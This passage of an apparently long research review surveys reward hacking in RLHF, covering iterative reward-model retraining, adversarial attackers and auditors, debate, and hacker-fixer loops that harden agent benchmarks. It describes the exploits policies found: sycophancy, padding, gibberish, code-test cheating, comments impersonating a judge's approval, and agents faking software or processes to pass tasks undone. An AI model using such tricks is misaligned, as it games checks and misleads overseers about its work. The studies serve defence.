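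New labels don't help much if labellers answer the wrong question. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To collect data on harmful requests, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers, so the models rarely saw an excellent answer to such a request. Another round of the same comparisons would probably not have supplied such answers. The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on more prompts about helpfulness, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer in future.

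In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta ran the loop with far more data. They trained five successive RLHF versions and collected about 1.4 million human comparisons in batches, using the latest policies. In each round, they chose among candidate policies mainly by the newest reward models' scores, and they later had people rate the major versions.

They also looked for reward hacking by scoring answers with a second reward model trained on public comparisons. They had "not yet observed" any divergence and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason, but they had no run without updates for comparison. They had also trained their main reward models partly on public comparisons, so the second model may have shared some of the main models' mistakes.

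Llama 2's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller when GPT-4 judged than when Meta's own reward models did, although GPT-4 still gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. Human raters gave the largest model 36% wins, 31.5% ties and, by subtraction, 32.5% losses. They saw a different set of prompts from the automated judges, with none on coding or reasoning, so bias in the automated judges may not explain the whole difference. These figures all describe policies, so they don't show whether the fifth reward model was harder to exploit than the first.

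Llama 2 also showed mild forgetting. Its third version got worse at writing rhyming lines after training only on answers from the second. For later versions, Touvron and colleagues added the best answers from all earlier rounds and reported that this solved the problem, but gave no figures. The policy lost this skill, so the case isn't evidence that a reward model lost an earlier correction.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that harmful answers fell over three rounds from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final policy. This result is also little evidence of how well the final graders would hold up against a new policy.

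### A prediction for k rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their single-round formula to $k$ rounds by dividing the total distance $d$ into equal steps. Each step covers $d/k$ and gains $(d/k)(a-b\log(d/k))$ in gold reward. Adding up the $k$ steps gives

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

The derivation assumes that $a$ and $b$ are the same in every round and that the distances add up, as they would if each round continued from the previous round's policy in the same direction. With the earlier invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.3$ and a total distance of 10, the formula predicts the following gains.

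| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 23.8 |

Four rounds more than double the gain because each round stops well before exploitation does much damage. The policy then trains against a new reward model and improves quickly again.

The last row can't be right. At ten rounds, the two logarithms cancel and the gain is $ad$, the same as for a grader with no exploitation ($b=0$). Beyond ten rounds, the formula predicts that a flawed grader will do better than one with no exploitation. The mistake comes from the single-round curve, which has an infinite slope at zero distance and so predicts implausibly large gains from very short rounds. Gao and colleagues say that the curve probably fails near zero and that the $k$-round result can hold only up to some maximum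 $k$, which they did not determine. A limit is also likely in practice, because a policy that has barely moved gives labellers much the same answers as before, so retraining adds little.

Even where the formula holds, retraining doesn't remove the loss caused by noise in the grader's score. If that score is the gold score plus random noise, training partly selects answers whose scores the noise happened to raise. Gao and colleagues attribute this loss to the $a$ term, which is the same however many rounds there are. It is also doubtful that $b$ stays constant, because more labels should make a grader harder to exploit, while the comparisons get harder as answers improve, as they did at Anthropic.

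### Four rounds against a known gold reward

Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment needed for the formula, though on small models. Their policy, Pythia-410M, had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. The gold reward, which supplied every label, was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a set of tools and data for simulating human feedback.

In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model picked the better answer to each, and the researchers trained a new reward model on these choices. They then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored its answers to 2,000 held-out prompts with both the reward model and the gold model. They used eight random seeds for every setting except one, which had four.

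They varied three choices that anyone running the loop has to make.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | Newest only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling gave the highest gold scores |
| Which reward model to optimise | Newest; average score of all models; lowest score from any model; one model with averaged weights | Little difference among the small models |
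| Where the policy starts | Original model; last policy; a blend of the last policy and its own starting point | The original model was safest |

The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round when comparisons were pooled and the policy was restarted from the original model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap remained after the fourth in every setting.

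Pooling may have worked best mainly because it used more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons, while the other two methods still used 1,000 each. A mixed sample of 1,000 did only slightly better than the newest 1,000, so old comparisons added little when the total stayed fixed.

The freshness of the labels also mattered. Reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also improved substantially by the fourth round, with no increase in data. No setting used all 4,000 labels in the first round, so we can't tell how much the pooled method gained from repetition. Bai and colleagues' comparison with equal amounts of data partly addresses this, and its result favours fresh answers.

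Combining reward models was more useful at the larger size of 160 million parameters, where averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest one did nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round. Both methods have to run every stored reward model during policy training, so they need more compute with each round.

Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They overoptimised early and again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of entropy during prolonged training. Blending the policies' weights helped on average but did not fix the seeds that had gone badly wrong.

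A better grader may therefore fail to repair a policy that an earlier grader has spoiled. Developers who see only that policy could easily conclude that retraining the grader has failed. They could check this by training a fresh policy against the retrained grader.

These results do not test the $k$-round formula directly. In the most successful setting, the policy restarted from the original model each round, so the distances did not accumulate across rounds. The setting that continued from the last policy is closer to the formula, but its rounds ran long enough to overoptimise, whereas the formula's gains come from stopping each round early.

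### What the average scores hid

Two reward models can give the same average score but differ in how many answers they rate as very good or very bad. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of scores. They first rescaled each model's scores to mean zero and variance one, because adding a constant or changing the units doesn't affect which policy scores highest.

They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two sets of numbers differ. If $r$ and $r'$ are independent draws from the grader's scores, and $g$ and $g'$ from the gold scores, then

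$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(r,r')]+\mathbb E[k(g,g')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(r,g)].$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for similar scores and close to 0 for distant ones. If the two distributions are identical, scores are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is zero.

Suppose the grader scores half the answers −1 and the other half +1, while the gold model scores 80% of them 0.5 and the other 20% −2. Both sets of scores have a mean of zero and a variance of one, but the gold model scores a fifth of the answers far below the rest. With the kernel $k(u,v)=e^{-(u-v)^2/2}$, the squared discrepancy is about 0.17.

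In each round of the experiments, the discrepancy first fell as the policy's answers came to resemble those the reward model had learned from. It then rose as the policy moved further away, and it rose fastest in the first round. So the graders still differed from the gold model on answers far from the starting policy, even in later rounds, when the average scores were much closer together.

The MMD can also mislead, because it doesn't depend on which answer got which score. If the grader gives +1 to the bad half of the answers and −1 to the good half, and the gold model does the reverse, the MMD is zero even though their scores differ on every answer. In the final round, reward models trained only on the newest comparisons had a consistently low MMD, yet pooling those comparisons with older ones produced better gold scores. Developers would also need to check whether the two models rank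 answers in the same order.

### What the plateau establishes

The evidence for flattening after three rounds comes from a single further round, and four rounds are too few to tell a ceiling from diminishing returns. In the invented example for the $k$-round formula, the second, third and fourth rounds add 2.1, 1.2 and 0.9, even though the formula has no upper limit. The pooled dataset also grew by a smaller percentage each round, by 100%, then 50%, then 33%.

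If there was a ceiling, its cause is uncertain. The reward models may have been too small to imitate a gold model with 7 billion parameters, which would fit the better results from reward models with 160 million. The policy may have been too weak to write much better answers, or restarting it each time may have limited how far it could improve.

Still, the experiment is stronger evidence than a flat training curve. In the settings that restarted the policy, each round trained a fresh copy of the original model against a frozen grader. This is one way to tell whether a grader is robust or the policy has just stopped testing it. The later graders did better on this test, but the small remaining gap shows that they were not fully robust.

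The result covers only policies that began as the same 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Another model family might have found exploits that Pythia did not. The prompts all came from one dataset. The gold model stayed the same throughout, so the narrowing gap shows that the graders learned to match its scores, including any that people would reject.

Wolf and colleagues describe an equilibrium that repeated retraining might reach. A reward model is performatively stable if training a policy against it, then retraining it on that policy's answers, produces the same reward model again. Known proofs that repeated retraining reaches this equilibrium assume that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often violates that assumption, so the proofs don't guarantee that retraining will converge.

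Even stability wouldn't imply robustness, because a stable grader can still overrate answers that training never samples, such as the garbled ones in the earlier four-answer example.

Extending the experiment would not take much compute. One setting with one seed took about 35 hours on one A100 GPU, plus 18 hours for scoring by the gold model. Running eight rounds and then training a model from a different family against the last grader would address the two largest gaps.

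### Later and larger runs

No one seems to have published a larger version of this experiment in 2025 or 2026. Two papers from 2026 come closest. One studies how the loop can fail, and the other reports a long production run.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can reinforce a reward model's errors. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, and the reward model is then retrained on those answers. They call this alignment collapse and attribute it to a term missing from the usual training objective, which treats the reward model as fixed even though the policy's answers will shape the next version.

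Their correction lowers the reward for answers that the grader overrates and raises it for those it underrates. In simplified form, the corrected reward is

$$r-c\,(r-U),$$

where $r$ is the grader's score, $U$ is the true value and $c$ depends on how strongly the score would respond to retraining on that answer. In the four-answer example, a padded answer originally scored 0.9 and was worth 0.4. If $c$ is 0.5, its corrected reward is 0.65, which is less than the honest answer's 0.7. Since $U$ is normally unknown, a second version of the method estimates the error from how much scores changed between the last two versions of the reward model.

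In a simulation with a known true reward, the standard policy approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and using a larger one could help considerably. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' results for larger reward models.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 iterations and retrained only the reward model's final layer. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, a separate judge preferred the corrected policy to the standard one in 63.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. Unlike the standard method, this correction had access to the labelling model's preferences when choosing answers to train on. A second corrected version, which had to estimate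 the error, won 54.6%, with nearly half of the comparisons tied. These results show that the corrections helped, but they don't show that the standard policy collapsed, because no comparison included the starting model.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a much longer run with real users. Its developers produced 15 versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before launch and eight after. They tracked human win rates, the reward model's performance, and user engagement in randomised online tests, and reported sustained gains in engagement across millions of interactions. Engagement is measured outside the reward model, so the gains are more than a rise in the proxy score. But users may also spend more time with a model that flatters them, so a policy that exploits the reward model through flattery could raise engagement too.

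## What happened when learned graders were trained against attackers?

Retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons corrects an exploit only after a policy has started to use it. Several groups have instead trained one model to find another's mistakes, either to repair the grader or to correct its scores during training. They mostly report that the resulting policies are better, but few separately tested whether the finished grader could withstand a new attacker.

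### Attacking one reward model with the help of another

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker to write answers that one reward model rates well and another rates badly. Both reward models stayed frozen while the attacker learned. Their method, Adv-RM, rescales both models' scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then gives the attacker this reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

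$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the second model's. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt, and the constant $C$ is large enough that answers below the threshold always earn less. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

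Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. The attacker gets a reward of 30.2 for an answer that the target scores 0.2 and the second model scores −3. It gets 12 for an answer that they score 2 and −1, and −18 for an excellent answer that both score 2. The attacker is therefore rewarded most for answers that the second model scores as low as possible and the target still scores above average. This is close to rewarding an attacker for the gap between proxy and gold scores, with the second reward model in place of the gold reward.

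In the first experiment, the gold scores came from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The target and the second model had 8 billion parameters each and differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. An attack counted as successful if the target scored the answer above average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker made four attempts at each prompt, and the researchers kept the one on which the two smaller models disagreed most. Every attack on the test prompts succeeded.

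Ordinary training was a much weaker test of the same grader. A policy trained only to raise the target's score succeeded on 1.3% of test prompts, even after three times the number of training steps that gave the best results. Its answers were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. The attacker's success also depended on the details of its reward. Its success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 16% when the reward weighted the two models equally, and to zero when the threshold was removed.

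Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer to an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model attacked | Success according to human annotators | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
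| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper's introduction puts the success rates at over 80%, but only five of these nine figures are that high. The 24% probably reflects the judge more than the reward model, since the researchers note that attacks can fool language-model judges too.

Each reward model had a different weakness. The first gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, so exploits found in one reward model may be a poor test of another.

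### Patching until the attack fails

To patch a reward model, the researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer that had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary answer as better. They needed no new human labels because they used the second reward model to identify bad answers. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, so they stopped.

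The researchers patched only 8-billion-parameter reward models they had trained themselves, not the three leading ones. Policies trained against the patched models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an unpatched one. In the experiment with known gold scores, patching only slightly raised the best score a policy reached. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, far too little to predict the difference in stability.

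Stopping when an attack fails is better than stopping when the training curves are flat, because someone has searched the current grader for exploits. But both rounds used the same kind of attacker, which can miss answers that every reward model in the comparison overrates, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the target model overrates 100 kinds of exploit, and the second model overrates 60 of the same ones. The attacker is rewarded for finding only the other 40. Once the developers have patched those, the attack fails every time, even though 60 exploits remain. Shared errors are especially likely when the two models were trained on the same data in a different order.

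About 1,000 attack examples gave the best policies, and using more made them worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfitted because the attacks were too similar to one another. Two rounds also tripled the compute used, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

Developers can use disagreement between reward models with fewer resources by subtracting it from the reward, so that the policy earns less for answers on which the models differ. This lowers the reward for unfamiliar answers. Disagreement was almost useless for judging the quality of ordinary answers, where its correlation with the gold score was −0.05, but the correlation was −0.70 on the attacker's answers. A penalty for disagreement therefore adds mostly noise until the policy starts writing the kind of answer an attacker would. Policies trained against the patched reward model did at least as well as those trained with this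 penalty.

### A detector inside the reward model

Beigi and colleagues kept the reward model fixed and trained their hacker against an auditor meant to detect its exploits. The auditor is a network of 25 to 50 million parameters that takes as input the activations of the reward model's last layer before the score. It outputs $A$, the estimated probability that an answer is genuine. The hacker's reward is $R+0.5\log A$, minus a KL penalty, where $R$ is the reward model's score. The auditor's term lowers the reward by about 0.05 when $A$ is 0.9 and by about 1.5 when $A$ is 0.05.

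The auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. To pick out the suspicious ones, the researchers used the preferred and rejected answers that their dataset already had for each prompt. They calculated

$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the hacker's score minus the preferred answer's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. $C$ compares directions in the reward model's internal activity. It is near 1 if the hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does.

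If the rejected, preferred and hacker's answers score 1, 2 and 3, then $G$ is 1. If $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 0.8 and the answer looks like an exploit, but if $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is only 0.1. The filter can miss flattery if labellers liked it, because flattering answers would then lie in the preferred direction and the auditor would be unlikely to learn that they are bad. Beigi and colleagues say that failures of this kind may need other remedies.

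They also had to keep either side from getting too far ahead. For the first 200 steps, the auditor trained on a fixed schedule. After that, it trained only when its average $A$ for the hacker's recent answers was above 0.5, which meant the hacker was getting past it. A replay buffer held up to 1,000 earlier exploits that the auditor had missed. When the buffer was full, it dropped the ones the auditor now caught easily. This concentrates training on hard cases, but the auditor may later forget how to catch an exploit that the buffer has dropped.

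In the second stage, the researchers froze both the reward model and the auditor and trained a new policy on the gated reward $R\,A^{\gamma}$. They set $\gamma$ to 2 for sycophancy and excessive length, and to 3 for cheating on programming tests. On a balanced set of high-scoring answers, the average $A$ was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. At those averages, a $\gamma$ of 2 would leave a genuine answer with 79% of its reward and an exploit with 4%.

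The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy test measures whether the policy abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating on code | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
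| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Original reward model, gated by the auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor did better than Adv-RM on every measure. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to exploits on which Adv-RM's two reward models agree because they learned the same biases from the same data. The fourth row shows the effect of retraining on the hacker's answers without the auditor. This reduced sycophancy and cheating by more than Adv-RM did, and adding the auditor as a separate detector reduced them much further.

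The researchers explain the last step by saying that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix, which a policy can eventually get around, while the auditor keeps checking answers throughout training. That explanation is doubtful because the auditor was frozen during policy training, so it was just as fixed a target. The auditor may instead have been better than a single retrained score at telling exploits from good answers.

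The defence worked less well on kinds of exploit that the auditor hadn't trained on. Detection was scored by AUC, the probability that the auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so guessing gives 0.5. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on excessive length, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77, close to their scores on the kind they were trained on. Auditors trained on code exploits and tested on either of the other kinds, or the reverse, scored only 0.55 to 0.62. A policy gated by the sycophancy auditor still cheated on 48.2% of code problems, compared with 61.3% with no auditor and 19.6% with one trained on code.

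Exploitation transferred across that boundary more easily. A hacker trained only to cheat on code went from a sycophancy rate of 36.2% to 58.7%, although it received no reward for sycophancy. An auditor trained on one kind of exploit may therefore fail to stop a policy from learning another.

Beigi and colleagues argue that an auditor trained against a hacker can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary policy training. Their first stage had no numerical stopping rule, and they do not report, in the main text or appendix, testing the finished auditor against a newly trained hacker. The second-stage policy was a new opponent, but probably a weak one. A hacker trained on the gated reward had a verified exploit yield of 0.44, compared with 0.71 for the usual hacker, because good answers also earn the gated reward. The second-stage policy still cheated on 18.4% of code problems, almost five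 times the rate before reinforcement learning.

### Updating the reward model at every step

In Adv-RM and the auditor experiments, the final policy trains against a grader that has stopped changing. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead updated the policy and the reward model together at every step. Its reward model reads a maths question, a reference answer and the policy's answer, then estimates whether the policy's answer is correct.

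A rule-based checker kept the reward model from drifting. The checker was right about 345 of the 360 answers it accepted in a test, or 96%, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers because it couldn't read many formats. It is therefore a harsh grader but a good source of correct examples. At each step, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer the checker had accepted so that it reached a wrong result. They then trained the reward model to score the original above the rewrite.

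Two small policies were trained for 10 passes through 10,000 problems. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH500, a set of test problems.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.6% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.7% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.1% |

Around step 120, the policy trained against the frozen reward model began to collapse while its reward jumped to nearly 1. With updates, the reward stayed at about 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The collapse was severe on all five benchmarks. (The paper prints an average of 38.91% for that policy, but its five listed scores average 29.2%.)

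On a fixed test, the frozen reward model was 89.4% accurate, and the updated one stayed near 89.7% throughout training. It would have been impossible to predict from these figures alone that one would ruin a policy and the other would not.

The updates may have removed the weakness, or they may have kept changing the reward model so that no single exploit earned high reward for long. The wrong examples were rewrites of correct answers, so the reward model may never have trained on the exploit that ruined the other run. In the GAN experiment described earlier, a discriminator guided its generator well while both were learning, then rewarded worse images once it was frozen. Researchers could test for the same problem here by freezing the final reward model and training a new policy against it. If that policy got well past step 120 without collapsing, the weakness would probably be gone. Hong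 and colleagues don't include this test in their main experiments.

The method also depends heavily on the checker. Averaged over the five benchmarks, co-training beat using the checker alone as the reward by only 0.54 percentage points for Qwen and 0.50 for a small Llama model, so developers could get most of the benefit in maths without co-training. For tasks without such a checker, they would have no reliable source of correct examples.

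### A critic that chooses what to check

Some answers have too many requirements to check them all. A biography may contain dozens of claims, and a program may have to handle an unlimited range of inputs. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to pick the requirement that an answer is most likely to fail, and an external validator checks only that one. The critic earns the reward if the answer fails the check, and the policy earns it if the answer passes.

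The idea follows from the definition of a fully correct answer. Let $V(x,y,c)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to prompt $x$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 otherwise. The answer is fully correct if the smallest of these values is 1. The critic's job is to find that minimum, so training becomes the game

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\kappa}\ \mathbb E\left[V(x,y,c)\right],$$

where the policy $\pi$ writes $y$ and the critic $\kappa$ chooses $c$. If one claim out of 20 is false, checking a random claim finds it 5% of the time. A perfect critic would find it every time with a single check.

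The validator for biographies was FactScore, which compares claims with Wikipedia. Training raised the share of correct claims in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%, using 77,000 checks. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% with 439,000 checks. The critic's advantage was smaller on programming benchmarks, where the policy averaged 56.6%, compared with 55.9% for one trained on a fixed set of tests.

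Wu and colleagues also froze the critic in one run and gave random verdicts in another. These results are for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic, random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic, real verdicts | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic, real verdicts | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

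The policy trained with a frozen critic had the highest share of correct claims, partly because it made fewer claims. By the end of training, the validator was clearing about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic challenged, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. Much of that 81% pass rate came from the policy learning what the frozen critic tends to detect, so the rate alone doesn't show that training succeeded. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%.

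In this system, the critic attacks the policy's answers, but nothing attacks the validator. The run with random verdicts shows how much the system depends on the validator being right. In the biography experiments, FactScore was both the validator and the main measure of success, so a policy that had learned to write false claims that FactScore marks as true would have scored better in both training and evaluation. A separate fact-checker could have ruled this out.

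### Debate before a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a policy (the solver) solved competition-style maths problems and a critic argued that each solution was wrong. There was no validator to settle the argument, so a frozen, weaker model read both sides and judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge was sampled eight times for each solution, and each side's reward was the fraction of verdicts in its favour. If six favoured the solver, for example, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

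The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the result, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Fell while the reward rose |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% | Stayed near the peak |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% | Levelled off |

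Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The difference at the peak is only two percentage points, but the researchers consider the stability afterwards more important. Without correct answers, developers wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method whose results don't get worse after the peak is much safer to use.

They measured the judge by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If the judge accepts $a$ correct and $b$ wrong solutions and rejects $c$ correct and $d$ wrong ones, it is

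$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of these and 90 of the 300 wrong ones. Its MCC is about 0.61. Later in training, it might accept all 700 correct solutions and 270 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.97 although the policy is no more accurate, and the judge's MCC falls to about 0.27. The judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 73%, because most solutions are still correct.

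In the real runs with the judge alone, MCC fell steadily. The policy learned to add comments impersonating the judge or a critic approving the solution. It did this in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation didn't appear, though the policy still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

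Slower learning could explain part of this stability. Debate training used a quarter of the judge-only learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver probably changed less over the same number of steps. Training the judge-only policy at the lower rate would help separate the effect of slower learning from that of debate.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think players in debate training will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned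 to win with spurious objections.

To test an even weaker judge, the researchers turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its assessments to 50 words. The critic then often invented quotations or accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. When the solver could reply to the critique, accuracy rose to nearly what the stronger judge had achieved with a critique alone.

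As in the biography experiments, the critic had to keep learning. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions also failed, and policies exploited that judge even faster.

Another result suggests why judges are so easy to exploit. When the researchers trained on only 20% of the problems, policies rewarded for correct answers generalised much worse to new problems, but policies rewarded by the judge lost little of their ability to convince it. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few exploitable prompts could teach a policy an exploit that it uses everywhere.

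To check whether the solver and critic were still improving, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers and critics from different checkpoints. The solver made clear progress until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear cycling. But they matched each checkpoint only with opponents from 5% of training earlier or later, so they could have missed a cycle that took a third of the run. They also didn't test against critics or solvers from separate runs.

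### Sources of truth and new attackers

| Experiment | What trained | What stayed frozen | When training stopped | Outside source of truth during training | New attacker against the finished grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | An attacker, then a new reward model | Both reward models during each attack | When the attack failed, after two rounds | Preference labels and a second reward model | Yes, of the same kind |
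| Beigi and colleagues | A hacker and an auditor, then a policy | The reward model, and later the auditor | No numerical rule for the first stage | Preference labels, with preferred answers checked by task-specific measures | No |
| Hong and colleagues | The policy and the reward model | The rule-based checker | After 10 passes through the data | Reference answers and the checker | None in the main experiments |
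| Wu and colleagues | The policy and the critic | The validator | After about 16 rounds for biographies | The validator's verdicts | None in the main experiments |
| Kenton and colleagues | One model as solver and critic | The judge | Well after accuracy levelled off | None | None, only neighbouring checkpoints |

The systems that relied on a checker or validator needed the most outside help, and they are the hardest to apply to open-ended work. Adv-RM and the auditor needed only preference data and reward models for training, so they inherit the labellers' mistakes. Debate used no correct answers in training, but maths problems have definite answers, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of them itself. It couldn't check advice or a research plan this way, and developers adjusting the word limit would see how often the critic won but not how often it should have won.

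Only Adv-RM's stopping rule included a new attack on the current grader, and that attack could find only errors that the second reward model didn't share. A stronger test would use an attacker from another model family and a second reward model trained on different data.

The auditor still needs to be tested against a new hacker, trained with the evasion reward while the auditor is frozen and scored by the same measures of sycophancy and cheating. The full method took about 72 hours on eight GPUs, so repeating only the attack should be practical. For debate, researchers could freeze the trained critic and the judge, then train a new solver against both. If the new solver learned to fool them, debate would still be useful for training a policy, but developers would have to keep training the critic every time they used debate.

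## What happened when graders of code and agent tasks were attacked and patched in rounds?

If developers add a line of code to a test suite that rejects an exploit, the line keeps working until someone changes it, whereas a neural network can forget a patch. But a policy that works on the same computer as the grader can pass by tampering with files, tools or timers that the grader relies on, as well as by writing an answer that the tests wrongly accept. Patches can also be too strict and reject honest solutions that the developers didn't anticipate.

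To find out how common such weaknesses are, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told the models to pass without doing the work and hid the graders' code. A language-model judge classed 3,632 of the 4,848 passing runs as exploits, covering 323 tasks (16%). One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and models passed it with fake software packages, a fake process or a fake version of the command that reports resolutions. Patching any one of these exploits would have left the other two working.

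The 16% figure is uncertain. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) reports 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. For Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47 between the two papers. Both papers report the same three models and the same 3,632 exploits, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted overlapping tasks, not from new attacks.

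### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong, Segal and colleagues then built a loop in which language models attack and repair each grader.

1. A solver attempts the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the researchers drop the task.
2. A hacker gets three attempts to pass without doing the task. After a failure, it sees a summary of what went wrong.
3. If the hacker succeeds, a fixer reads the record of the exploit and edits the grader or its environment. The fixer can also decide that the hacker actually solved the task honestly.
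4. A solver attempts the task with the patched grader. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and the fixer tries again.
5. The loop stops when the hacker fails all three attempts in a round, or after ten rounds.

To widen the search, the method also lets the hacker read the grader's code for the first eight rounds and lets fixers working on different tasks share patches through a common pool. The researchers hoped this would let a weak hacker prepare a grader for stronger hackers. Gemini 3 Flash played both hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 then attacked the patched graders.

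### Zero successful attacks on KernelBench

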